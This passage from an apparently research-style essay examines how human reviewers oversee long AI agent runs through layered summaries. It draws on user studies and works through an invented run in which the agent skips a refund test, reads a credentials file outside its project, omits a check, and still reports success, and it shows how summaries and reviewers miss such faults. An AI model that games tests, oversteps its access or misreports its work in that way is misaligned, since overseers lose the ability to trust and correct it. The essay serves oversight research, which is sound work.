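To estimate how likely a reviewer with the layered summary is to find fault A, the skipped refund test, suppose a model wrote the summary from the bottom up, with the same retention of 0.8 at each level as before. Reviewers open a line that shows a sign of the fault with probability 0.9 and any other line with probability 0.1. Once they reach the raw steps, they recognise the fault with probability 0.9.

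| What the lines show | Chance of this case | Chance of opening both lines | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sign in both lines | 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.518 |
| A sign in the group line only | 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.014 |
| No sign in either | 0.20 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.002 |

The products add up to 0.535, the chance that the reviewer reaches the steps. Multiplying by 0.9 gives a detection rate of 0.48.

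Out of 100 such reviews, then, 52 miss the fault. In 47 of them the reviewer never opens the right group, and in 34 of those 47 the phase line contained no sign of the fault. In the other five of the 52, the reviewer looks at the skip marker but doesn't understand what it means. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* uses the term *search error* for the medical equivalent of never opening the right group, where the eyes never land on the critical part of the image.

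| Change to the assumptions | Chance of finding fault A |
|---|---|
| None | 0.48 |
| Reviewers open lines without a sign 30% of the time | 0.52 |
| A program copies the event from the group level to its own top-level line | 0.65 |
| Both lines retain the sign with probability 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Both lines always retain the sign | 0.73 |

More diligent opening gains four percentage points but adds roughly half an hour, because in the 11 phases other than phase 8 the reviewer would read about ten sound groups instead of one. Better lines gain 18 points without taking more of the reviewer's time. Copying the event straight to the top does almost as well, even though the model still misses it one time in five, because the sign no longer has to get through a second summary and the reviewer has only one line to open.

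All the inputs are invented, so 0.48 is not an estimate of what real reviewers find. Different inputs could also change the ranking of the remedies. If each line retained a sign only 40% of the time, the chance of finding the fault would be 0.14, and opening more of the silent lines would raise it to 0.22, a larger gain than before in both absolute and relative terms. The calculation also treats the probabilities as independent, but reviewers are probably more likely to overlook a sign that barely survived the summarizing ("resolved most of the failures"). It also omits misleading signs on sound lines, which would use up the reviewer's time before they reached phase 8.

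Whatever the values, the reviewer's care and the summary's retention each limit how often the fault is found. Even with perfect lines, these reviewers miss it 27% of the time. Reviewers who follow every sign but open nothing else still miss it 36% of the time with the 0.8 lines.

### How often people click through

The value of 0.1 for opening lines without a sign may seem low. The best large measurement of something similar comes from web search, where Google puts an AI-written summary above many of its results. The summaries have a median length of 67 words and link to their sources, so a reader can check one in a click or two.

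Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* used March 2025 browsing records from 900 US adults. Of their 68,879 searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary, and 88% of those summaries cited three or more sources.

| What people did next | Pages with an AI summary | Pages without |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1% of visits | – |
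| Ended the browsing session | 26% of pages | 16% of pages |

The comparison between the two columns is weaker than it looks because the searches differ. Summaries appeared for 8% of searches of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more, and people who type a full question may want only a short answer. Pew identified which searches produced a summary by rerunning them in April, so some people may have seen a different page in March.

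The 1% doesn't depend on that comparison, but it's a poor guide to how often a reviewer would drill down, because a reviewer has a duty to check the answer, unlike someone looking up when a shop closes. It does show that putting the evidence one click away isn't enough to get people to look at it.

In *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), which shares its title with Nielsen's article, Springer and Whittaker studied people who had more reason to look at the details. They built the E-meter, a program that rates how positive or negative writing is. One version showed only an overall meter, and the other also coloured each word according to its effect on the rating. Seventy-four people wrote about an emotional experience with each version, so they could judge better than the program how positive or negative their writing was.

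Before trying the two versions, people expected the one with coloured words to be more accurate. Afterwards, they split evenly between it and the plain meter. Nearly a quarter of those who chose the meter said it took the whole context into account, but both versions ran the same model, which looked only at individual words. The coloured version revealed mistakes that the meter hid, such as marking a writer's most negative word as unimportant.

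In a second study, interviews with students suggested that people form a simple theory of how a system works and examine that theory only when something contradicts it. Springer and Whittaker concluded that designers should start with simplified feedback, which helps users form such a theory, and offer detail to those who want it. This is sensible for a product that people need to understand, but worrying for a review tool, because the simplified feedback raised people's opinion of the system partly by hiding its errors.

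In one of two E-meter experiments in Springer's doctoral thesis, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), 41 people used either the plain meter or the coloured words. The coloured words made the system seem more accurate when the overall rating was far from what people expected, but less accurate when it was about right, because people then noticed individual mistakes. So the detail would have made people more critical when they were satisfied with the overview, which is when they would have had the least reason to open it.

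The other experiment measured how long people look. Fifty-three people wrote two texts each, and the program interrupted them three times per text to show the coloured words for as long as they liked. They looked longest the first time and less with repetition. They looked 7.25% longer for each point of difference between the overall rating and the one they expected, on a scale from 0 to 3, so even the largest surprise added only about 23%. Everybody saw the detail, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have clicked to see it. But it suggests that surprise is a fairly weak motive for looking at detail, and a smooth summary line gives no surprise. It also suggests putting the most important lines early in a review, before the reader's attention to detail wears off.

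### Stopping after the first find

A reviewer who opens the details and finds a fault may also be tempted to stop there. Radiologists have known since the 1960s that a reader who finds one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another, an effect called *satisfaction of search*. According to Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), in *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*, such misses may account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error.

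In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with photographs of forests in which they had hidden semi-transparent faces. Some faces were easy to see and others blended into the leaves. Participants had an average of 30 seconds per image to find every face. The hard faces were identical whether or not the image also contained an easy one.

| Hard faces found | Alone | With an easy face in the same image |
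|---|---|---|
| 60 people without medical training | 58.3% | 48.1% |
| 18 radiologists | 68.5% | 50.0% |

The untrained group also gave up sooner when they had found the easy face and missed the hard one, after 12.8 seconds on average, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone. Those who stopped soonest after a first find tended to show the largest drop, although the correlation was modest (−0.32). A programming error prevented the same analysis for the radiologists, and there were also too few of them for a reliable test.

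Earlier research gives less support to the idea that people miss the second target because they stop searching. Adamo and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which radiologists spent just as long on images with two abnormalities as on images with one, and still missed more. Other explanations, each with some experimental support, are that the first find primes people to look for more of the same kind, or that it occupies attention and memory. People missed fewer second targets when the first one disappeared from the display once found, and people who expected a second target searched for longer.

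The same could happen when someone reviews an agent run. A reviewer might open phase 8, find the skipped refund test and spend ten minutes working out why the agent skipped it. The review feels productive, the developer has something to send back, and the credentials file in phase 10 stays unread. If the priming explanation is right, the reviewer may keep looking, but for other skipped tests.

A reviewer deciding whether to approve the work can reasonably stop there, since one serious fault is enough to reject it. But after the agent repairs the refund test, the next reviewer checks only that repair and assumes a colleague has looked at the rest.

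*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a lump in her right breast. The mammogram showed a mass there, but readers overlooked a subtler change in the left breast that later proved to be a second cancer. The paper recommends a structured survey of the images before concentrating on the main finding. A layered summary can support the same habit by letting the reviewer record a fault in one click, then folding that line away and returning the reviewer to the list of lines still to open.

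### A reading plan

When reviewers plan what to open before the review, their choices don't depend on how promising each summary line looks. The plan selects some items by rule and others at random.

The rules pick out lines by what the agent touched or failed to do, however harmless the wording sounds. The obvious lines to open are those for the six kinds of event that deserve their own top-level line. The reviewer should also open the evidence for every claim the approval depends on, such as the final test run behind "no failures", and any line that names no file, command or result, such as "Updated the scoring function".

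In the invented run, a reviewer following these rules would open the three groups that contain step 731, step 902 and the last test run. Reading them takes ten minutes. The rules also cover fault C, because a required check that never ran is one of the six kinds of event.

Rules can't find a fault that nobody anticipated, so the rest of the plan is to open some lines that look sound. A program should draw them at random, because reviewers who choose for themselves will go back to following scent. If a reviewer opens 12 of the 120 groups, the chance of including a single bad one is 12 in 120, or 10%. If $k$ of the $N$ groups are bad and the reviewer opens $n$, the chance of including at least one is

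$$1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}$$

With five bad groups, this is about 42%. To reach 90%, the reviewer would need to open 44 groups, which takes almost two and a half hours. All these figures assume that the reviewer recognises every fault they read.

Sampling therefore catches repeated faults tolerably well but is a poor way to catch a rare one. If an agent wrote "verified" five times without verifying anything, a reviewer who opens 12 random groups has a fair chance of seeing it, but will usually miss a single misjudged edit.

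Drawing one group at random from each phase works a little better than drawing from the whole run. A single fault still has a 10% chance of being found, and the chance of finding at least one of five faults rises from 42% to 50% if they all lie in one phase. If they lie in five different phases, it is about 41%. A program can also favour groups in which the agent changed something. If half of the groups contain edits or commands, drawing nine from that half and three from the other gives a fault in the first half a 15% chance of being found and a fault in the second 5%. The draw should still include groups from the second half, since reading the credentials in the invented run changed nothing.

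Most teams will not accept forty minutes of random reading per run. Reading three groups takes ten minutes, and the results add up across runs. A sample this small mainly measures how reliable the summaries are. After 100 runs a team has opened 300 silent groups. If none contained a fault, the true fault rate is probably below 1%, with 95% confidence. With 120 groups in a run, a rate of 1% would still mean about one hidden fault per run. If the sample does turn up faults, the team learns what its summarizer tends to leave out and can add a rule.

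### Making reviewers open lines

Reviewers can ignore a reading plan, so a stricter design makes them follow it, for instance by disabling the approve button until they have opened certain lines. Designers call such measures *cognitive forcing functions*. They come from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses interrupt quick judgements.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forcing designs with 199 paid online workers. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one design, the suggestion appeared only if they clicked for it. In another, they answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion. In the third, they waited 30 seconds before seeing it. For comparison, other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation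 immediately, with or without a note about the AI's confidence.

The forcing designs significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the explanation at once. But people still accepted some suggestions that were worse than what they would have chosen alone, and they gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. The benefit went mainly to people high in *Need for Cognition*, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, so a team can't count on forcing to help its least engaged reviewers.

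This doesn't carry over directly to a layered summary. Buçinca and colleagues hid the AI's answer until people had thought for themselves, while a layered summary shows the AI's account and hides the evidence. A closer equivalent would withhold the agent's "completed" label, and perhaps the phase line's verdict on the tests, until the reviewer has seen the test output and formed a view.

Requiring a click is also a weak form of forcing, because a reviewer can open a line without reading it. Asking the reviewer a question can demand more. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task together with the draft it produced. Before judging the draft, some had to identify the plan's unstated assumptions, some had to reason about how the result would change if a key step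 were different, some did both, and a control group did neither.

Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase mental effort. Adding the what-if question may have been no better, or even worse. Participants thought the what-if question was more helpful, so a team shouldn't choose its prompts by asking reviewers which they like. The study covers plans for writing, which are much shorter than a trace, but the question about assumptions is easy to apply to one. For the line "Got the test suite to report no failures", an obvious assumption is that every test ran. A reviewer who writes that down knows what to look for in the test output, and the skipped refund test contradicts the assumption.

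The other decision is when to interrupt. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, compared checking an agent's work only at the end with checking at points a model chose to minimise the total expected time, including the time to diagnose and redo faulty steps. Forty-eight people supervised agents and repaired their mistakes both ways. They finished 13.54% sooner with intermediate checks, and 39 of them preferred working that way. In an earlier interview study with eight people, seven disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

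These results cover time and preference in tasks much shorter than 1,200 steps, and they don't show that people noticed more errors. They suggest that a few well-placed checks can save at least as much time as they take, which is a stronger case than there usually is for forcing people to check. In the invented run, a check at the end of phase 8 would reveal the skipped test with 400 steps left, and the developer could have it fixed before anything else depended on it.

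For a review after the run, it seems reasonable to require only the lines that the rules select and to let each team schedule the random sample. Reviewers may accept ten minutes of compulsory reading for a run that took an agent all day, but not for a 15-step session whose whole trace they could read in five minutes. The software should record how long each required line stayed open. If reviewers start to dismiss ten steps in three seconds, the list of required lines is probably too long, and with a compulsory delay they would only learn to look away until it ended.

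## What studies of people reviewing agent runs have found

Studies of menus, mammograms and meal pictures offer only indirect evidence of how people will use a layered summary, but in a few 2026 studies, people reviewed actual agent runs. Most of these studies had 20 participants or fewer. In some, a better display helped people report more problems, while in others it mainly made them more confident in their verdicts.

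### Small errors in a trace that already has levels

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, report three studies of Magentic-UI, Microsoft's web-agent interface, with 12 people in each. Magentic-UI already has most of the parts of a layered summary. It shows the agent's plan, the actions under each step and screenshots, and users can collapse a step into a short summary of its actions.

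The participants in the first study worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with agents but not with Magentic-UI. They ran three tasks at the same time. The table leaves out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza to the cart on a restaurant's site | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site to a file | 10 | 5 |
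| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures would be worse under stricter scoring, because the researchers accepted the agent's default choices unless a participant had asked for something else. They also reflect the combined performance of the person and the agent, since participants could edit the plan or take over the browser.

The aquarium task shows most clearly what people overlooked. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of the three worked out the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Only two of the 12 participants noticed that assumption, one because Magentic-UI prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching.

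In the one failed pizza order, the agent's log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant believed it, but the browser showed only two. So a reviewer who opens the most detailed level of a summary can still be misled if that level is the agent's own description of an action. That level has to include the recorded result, such as the page after a click or the output of a command.

Four participants focused on the final result rather than the trace, and four checked only when something in the output looked wrong. Three had doubts about the agent's process but decided not to check. One of them saw that the agent wasn't on the aquarium's official website, said this "kinda defeats the point", and trusted the answer anyway. Foraging theory predicts the first two habits when summary lines give no sign of a problem. The third is harder for a designer to fix because those participants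 had already noticed such a sign.

### A process or a list of requirements at the top

The second study compared three summaries of finished runs. Eight of the participants had also been in the first study. Participants imagined that they had set a task and come back to the result, and they judged whether the agent's answer was correct. The full trace was available beside the summary.

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order, as boxes joined by arrows.
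- The *citation* summary was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots.
- The *specification* listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, ticked if the agent had met them, and the assumptions the agent had made.

The paper reports percentages, which correspond to the counts below.

| Summary | Wrong answers recognised | Correct answers recognised | Average time on wrong answers |
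|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 427 s |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 294 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 542 s |

People gave six more right answers with the best summary than with the worst. Each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. When people answered wrongly, they had spent the most time with the specification, and the extra time alone could have helped them. For some tasks, the researchers counted "insufficient information" as a right answer.

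People's comments on their mistakes are more informative than the ranking. Six of the 12 people accepted a wrong answer at least once because the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement, and so do the 12 phase lines of the invented run. Upgrading the library, fixing the broken tests, updating the database settings and reporting completion is a sensible order of work, and it would look just as sensible if the agent had skipped a test.

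One participant ranked the specification first because it showed what the agent had been unable to find, while the other two designs gave an unfounded impression of confidence. But two participants said the specification separated the answer from its context, and people went back to the full trace eight times with it, compared with four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

Participants ranked the original Magentic-UI trace last for general preference but first for checking answers, because of its detail. This study didn't test people with only that trace, so it can't show whether the trace was in fact the best for checking answers.

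### No more errors found, but more confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the Magentic-UI trace. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the matching text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants had a soft limit of five minutes per task and could use a browser freely.

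Effect sizes in the table are *Hedges' g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. The researchers treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large.

| | Ordinary trace | With requirements and assumptions | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
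| Time when the person found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when the person missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Only the last interval excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the answers as independent although several came from the same people. The saving of 41 seconds on errors that people found is plausible but unproven.

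People caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with the ordinary trace and 13 of 24 with the new interface. The paper doesn't report these counts, but they follow from its averages. The difference in accuracy comes from two correct answers that people rejected with the ordinary trace. The requirements and links therefore didn't improve error detection in this study, though a sample this small could hide a real gain or loss.

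The rise in confidence also meant that confidence no longer helped identify mistakes. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were less sure (3.64) than people who accepted a right one (5.05). With the new interface, the two groups were about equally sure (4.82 and 4.71). Asking for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would have caught some mistakes with the ordinary trace, but it would not have singled them out with the new interface.

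The way the researchers made the annotations may explain part of this. They wrote them by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the interface showed a green tick. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that such ticks raised people's confidence. In the invented run, a list made this way would put a tick beside "existing tests pass", because the agent reported no failures. A program that read the test output would find 411 passes and one skip, and could show a question mark instead. So the experiment doesn't rule out that a list of independently checked requirements would help people find errors.

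Participants' habits also limited how much the interface helped. Ten participants checked things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic or whether the screenshots matched the text, and people who did this still missed errors elsewhere. Many redid the task in the browser. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the two conditions, and several participants said they wouldn't put in that much effort in everyday use.

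### When reviewers know that the run failed

Sheng and colleagues got a much better result with DiLLS, their tool that shows plans, actions and operations as separate levels. They compared it with a version that had a chronological log in place of the summaries. Twelve developers of multi-agent systems each diagnosed two runs, one with each version, and had 20 minutes per run. To get the runs, Sheng and colleagues gave Microsoft's multi-agent system Magentic-One 50 research questions and picked four that it had answered wrongly.

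| | Chronological log | DiLLS |
|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Confidence, 1 to 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |
| Failures reported by all three people who reviewed the run | 20% | 58% |
| Failures reported by only one of the three | 50% | 17% |

The differences in failures and confidence were both statistically significant. DiLLS helped most with impractical plans and with actions the agents had planned but skipped. One participant said that checking the log for skipped actions meant constantly scrolling between the plan and the operations. Another had never realised that agents could skip a task. A skipped action is similar to the missing integration check in the invented run, so these results are some evidence that people notice omissions more easily when the top level follows a plan.

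DiLLS takes its progress marks from the orchestrating agent. One developer noticed that the agents had labeled some operations as progress even though these had achieved no more than the previous plan. She opened the details and concluded that the agents had ignored information from earlier plans. The wrong label led her to look further only because she had her own idea of what progress would look like.

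Nobody knows how many of the reported failures were real. Sheng and colleagues write that it is hard to provide a ground truth because diagnosis depends on each person's experience and opinions. They asked participants for evidence and a proposed fix, but they didn't count false alarms. Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that the failures were real, because all three saw the same status marks and summaries and could have repeated the same mistake. The agreement percentages also seem to cover types of failure in a run rather than individual failures, since they would fit 12 items for DiLLS and 10 for the log, whereas participants reported 44 and 27 failures in total. Two people who both reported a skipped action may therefore have meant different ones.

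The two results probably differ mainly because the DiLLS participants knew that the runs had failed. Every run in that study had ended in a wrong answer, and the participants had to explain why. In the Magentic-UI studies, people had to decide whether anything was wrong, and they typically erred by accepting a wrong answer after seeing a plausible process. Someone who knows that the run failed can't make that mistake and has a reason to keep looking.

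The DiLLS study also compared its interface with a flat log, while the Magentic-UI study compared its new interface with a trace that already grouped and summarized the steps. Magentic-UI users had five minutes, while DiLLS users had 20, and the Magentic-UI researchers could mark users' verdicts as right or wrong. If Sheng and colleagues had mixed sound runs with failed ones, DiLLS users might also have accepted some of the failed runs, and with more confidence than when using the flat log.

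### When someone else supplies the question

A display can also help people answer a specific question about a run. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Watching to Steering* with VibeTrace, which shows a coding agent's work as a series of cards. Each card covers one stage of the run and shows its actions as connected nodes, with failed actions in red. Clicking a node opens the matching part of the conversation and execution records.

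The researchers took ten excerpts from real coding sessions and wrote a multiple-choice question about each, on what the agent had done, where an error was, or what had caused the error. Twenty people who had used coding agents each answered five questions with VibeTrace and five with the ordinary terminal display of OpenCode, the agent that VibeTrace builds on.

| | Terminal display | VibeTrace |
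|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76% | 95% |
| Average time per question | 99.7 s | 44.0 s |

Both differences were significant. This is the largest and cleanest advantage in any of these studies, but participants did not have to decide whether a run was sound. They knew from the question what to look for, saw the possible answers on the screen, and reviewed excerpts that each covered only part of a session. VibeTrace's results are therefore encouraging for diagnosis, where a developer may already know, for example, that refunds are broken. They provide little evidence about a reviewer whose only question is whether to approve a run that has just ended.

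Yan and colleagues also had eight experienced users complete two programming tasks with VibeTrace. Participants typically began in the conversation, used the overview to find a relevant part of the run, and then looked at the details. The researchers conclude that users want answers to specific questions rather than a complete history. In one participant's own project, the agent had researched two designs but failed to produce the web page he wanted. The trace showed three red nodes, and he found the cause by opening each one and then the summary of the last. The first was a rate limit on a web search, which had no effect on later steps. The other two occurred because the agent lacked permission to write files.

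In another case, the agent built an application without asking about its visual style, and the user disliked the result. No action had failed, so there would have been no red node to open. The user found the problem in the finished application, not in the trace.

### Reviewing each step as it happens

Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, argue that people should take part in decisions as the agent makes them, and that better review afterward isn't enough. Their agent, PISTA, works in Microsoft Excel and pauses after each step that changes data or affects later steps. It explains the step, shows the formula and the affected cells, and lets the user ask a question, edit that step or branch off in another direction.

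Sixteen people each completed one spreadsheet task with PISTA and one with a stripped-down version that made all its changes at once and then summarized them.

| | Stripped-down agent | PISTA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of task requirements met | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Issues detected per session | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| Points in people's explanations of what the agent did | 2.94 | 4.38 |

The difference in explanations was significant (p = 0.015). Across all 16 people, about 34 issues were detected with PISTA and 28 with the other agent, including issues that the tool itself detected. Sabouri and colleagues don't report this difference as significant. People understood the agent's work considerably better with PISTA and may have found slightly more problems, but their spreadsheets were about as good as before. Roughly half of the requirements were unmet with either agent.

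Trust increased here too. One participant said that trusting PISTA more meant they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Another still checked by hand but trusted the result more. The quality of the spreadsheets did not improve, so it is hard to know whether the extra trust was justified.

The study also can't show that taking part works better than reviewing afterwards, because PISTA added pauses, explanations, formulas, edits and branches all at once, while the other agent gave people only a summary. People who received the same explanations and formulas after the run, with one expandable line per step, might have understood the work just as well. That comparison would be the useful one for a run of 1,200 steps, where nobody can approve every step as it happens.

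### Decisions nobody asked about

An agent can also carry out a task correctly and still make a choice that the user would have rejected. In the research workflow that Suh and colleagues describe, for example, the agent's scoring threshold discarded partially correct answers. One of their participants described silent choices like this as points where the agent picked one of five options as "a matter of taste" despite having no taste.

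*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) tested whether showing people the options an agent didn't take helps them review its work. Forty-eight people reviewed data analyses using displays that showed different numbers of alternative paths. They rarely thought of alternatives on their own, but if the display included some, they were less likely to rely on the agent when they shouldn't have. This suggests that the top level of a summary should mention alternatives. A line such as "Scored answers by exact match; partial credit would change the ranking" gives the reviewer more to disagree with than "Scored the answers."

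The result seems to conflict with the third Magentic-UI study, where listing the agent's assumptions in the interface didn't help people find more errors. The tasks may explain the difference. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used questions with one accepted answer, so participants' own preferences didn't count, and half of the participants said the assumptions would be more useful in daily life than they were in the study. Showing alternatives should help when the reviewer knows something about the goal that the agent didn't, but it can't help much when the agent has misread a page and reported the mistake as fact.

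Two smaller sources suggest that people value seeing these decisions, though neither shows that people correct more of them. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) gave people a tool that showed how an AI system had contributed to decisions in their work with it. Several were surprised by how much the system had decided without explicit instruction. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), a program called SIDECAR shows users the agent's decisions while they wait for it. One participant said SIDECAR pointed out "places where I had to make decisions that I didn't think about."

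Which decisions to show depends on the reviewer. A designer without a coding background used SIDECAR while building a prototype, and it showed her real gaps in an algorithm her application used. She considered this irrelevant because she had deliberately left that part to the agent. She wanted to know where the spacing and the font had come from. A developer reviewing the same run might care more about the gaps in the algorithm. Presets based on the reviewer's purpose could therefore also need to account for what the reviewer has chosen to delegate.

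Everyone Suh and colleagues interviewed said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant and productive, and less when they couldn't. One person, whose agent sometimes listed options with its reasons, followed its top recommendation 80% of the time. The recommendations may have been good, or a well-argued list of options may be easy to agree with, but nobody checked which.

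### How people check agents in daily work

In interviews, developers describe much lighter checking than any of these experiments required. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues with 17 developers, who relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of full review. They also cite a study by Catalan and colleagues of four software engineers, who engaged less with the agent's output as a task went on and overlooked details in it. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, but the finding agrees with interviews and a survey of practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). How closely those practitioners monitored an agent depended on time and fatigue, as well as how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent.

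The experiments probably overstate how carefully people read long runs in practice. A reviewer who opens a 1,200-step run at the end of the day has less energy than a volunteer in a one-hour study with a researcher watching.

Some people also distrust the summaries. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of coding agents before building VibeTrace. Most reviewed a run after it had finished. They questioned whether the agent's own summaries were reliable and wanted evidence from observable actions instead. The developers in Dhanorkar's interviews mostly spot-checked, though distrust of a summary would seem to be the best reason to read the details beneath it.

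Chen and colleagues compared several strategies for overseeing agents that operate a computer. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. This suggests that the first priority for a layered summary is to get the faulty step in front of the reviewer, which the calculation for the skipped refund test also suggested. But Chen's study concerns oversight strategies in general, so it is only indirect evidence about summaries.

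### How far down people read

None of the four groups that tested a review interface on set tasks reports how many lines people expanded or which steps they read. The table shows the closest information each group reported.

| Study | Evidence about depth of reading |
|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | Participants' accounts of what they checked |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, three summaries | People went back to the full trace 14 times in about 105 reviews |
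| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Everyone used the text trace at some point |
| Sheng and colleagues | Comments in interviews |
| Yan and colleagues, set questions | None |
| Yan and colleagues, experienced users | Share of time in each panel, judged by cursor movement |
| Sabouri and colleagues | How many people used each feature |

The 14 returns to the trace are the closest measure of how often people drilled down into the details. If each came from a different review, people went back to the trace in 13% of reviews. Only half of the participants used it at all. But the trace was on the screen the whole time, so people could have read some of it without the researchers noticing. Several people also did not look at every screenshot when a piece of evidence had more than one.

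In the VibeTrace study, six of the eight experienced users spent most of their time in the trace panel, and the other two spent more than half of theirs in the conversation panel. These times don't show how deeply anyone read, because the trace panel contains both the overview and the individual nodes, and some of the detail opens in the conversation panel. A cursor can also rest in one panel while the person reads another.

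PISTA's figures come closer to showing how many people looked beneath the summary. Ten of the 16 people used the explanations of individual steps, but only six used the display of formulas and affected cells, where a wrong formula would be easiest to see.

Nobody measured how far into the details people read in the Magentic-UI experiment, so we can't tell why they missed the 11 errors with each interface. They may never have opened the right step, or they may have opened it and seen nothing wrong. The first problem calls for better summary lines or required reading, and the second for clearer evidence in the most detailed layer.

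No group compared the same summary with and without the ability to expand its lines, so none of the gains can be attributed to drilling down. DiLLS, for example, differed from the log it was compared with in its summaries, status marks and links between levels, all at once. No group separated the errors that were still visible at the top level from those it hid, either. The researchers in the Magentic-UI experiment could easily have done this, because they wrote the annotations themselves and knew which requirements they had wrongly ticked.

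The runs were also short enough for people to judge in minutes, up to 20 in the DiLLS study. No group reports testing people on runs of close to 1,200 steps, where a reviewer has to skip almost everything. None of the four studies tested whether people would notice an unauthorized action that left the result intact, such as reading the credentials at step 902. The faults they studied led to a wrong answer, a failed action or a spreadsheet that didn't meet its requirements.

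## Testing a layered summary with planted faults

With so little evidence from studies, a team that wants to rely on a layered summary has to test its own. It can plant known faults in real runs, give reviewers different displays and count how many faults they find. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test of this type, in which machine-learning researchers looked for errors in a paper written by an agent, with or without an AI audit tool. Everyone received the same paper with the same inserted errors.

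### Planting the faults

The team starts with runs of its own agent and makes two versions of each, one sound and one with a single fault. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built such pairs for a simulated customer-support agent. A program changed one step and replayed the edited run, so the later results followed from the change. The three faults in the invented run need different edits:

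- **One bad step.** Add the skip marker to the refund test and run the tests again, so that the output shows 411 passes and one skip.
- **An action out of scope.** Insert a step that reads a credentials file outside the project, with its real result.
- **A missing check.** Remove the integration check, every step that responded to it, and any mention of it in the closing report.

The usual summarizer then summarizes both versions, and nobody edits the summaries by hand. The team should finalize the summarizer's prompt before choosing the faults. Otherwise, it may tune the prompt to catch those faults.

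The sound versions also need checking, because Wang and colleagues found at least one faulty segment in more than a third of successful research runs. If a reviewer rejects a supposedly sound run, someone should look for the reported problem in the trace before counting the rejection as false.

### A first check without reviewers

Before recruiting anyone, a team can check whether the summary lines keep a sign of each planted fault. For each pair of runs, the summarizer writes the lines above the fault ten times per version, and a model judges whether each line shows a sign of the fault. If the summarizer works from the bottom up, each repeat for faults A and B reads only about 5,400 tokens to rewrite one group line and one phase line.

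The table shows invented results, as the number of lines out of ten with a sign of the fault.

| Planted fault | Group line, faulty run | Group line, sound run | Phase line, faulty run | Phase line, sound run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, skipped test | 8 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| B, credentials read | 9 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| C, missing integration check | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Fault B nearly always leaves a sign at the group level but rarely at the phase level, so it needs its own line at the top. Fault C seems to leave a sign in three out of ten phase lines, but the model also reported a sign in two phase lines for the run that did include the check.

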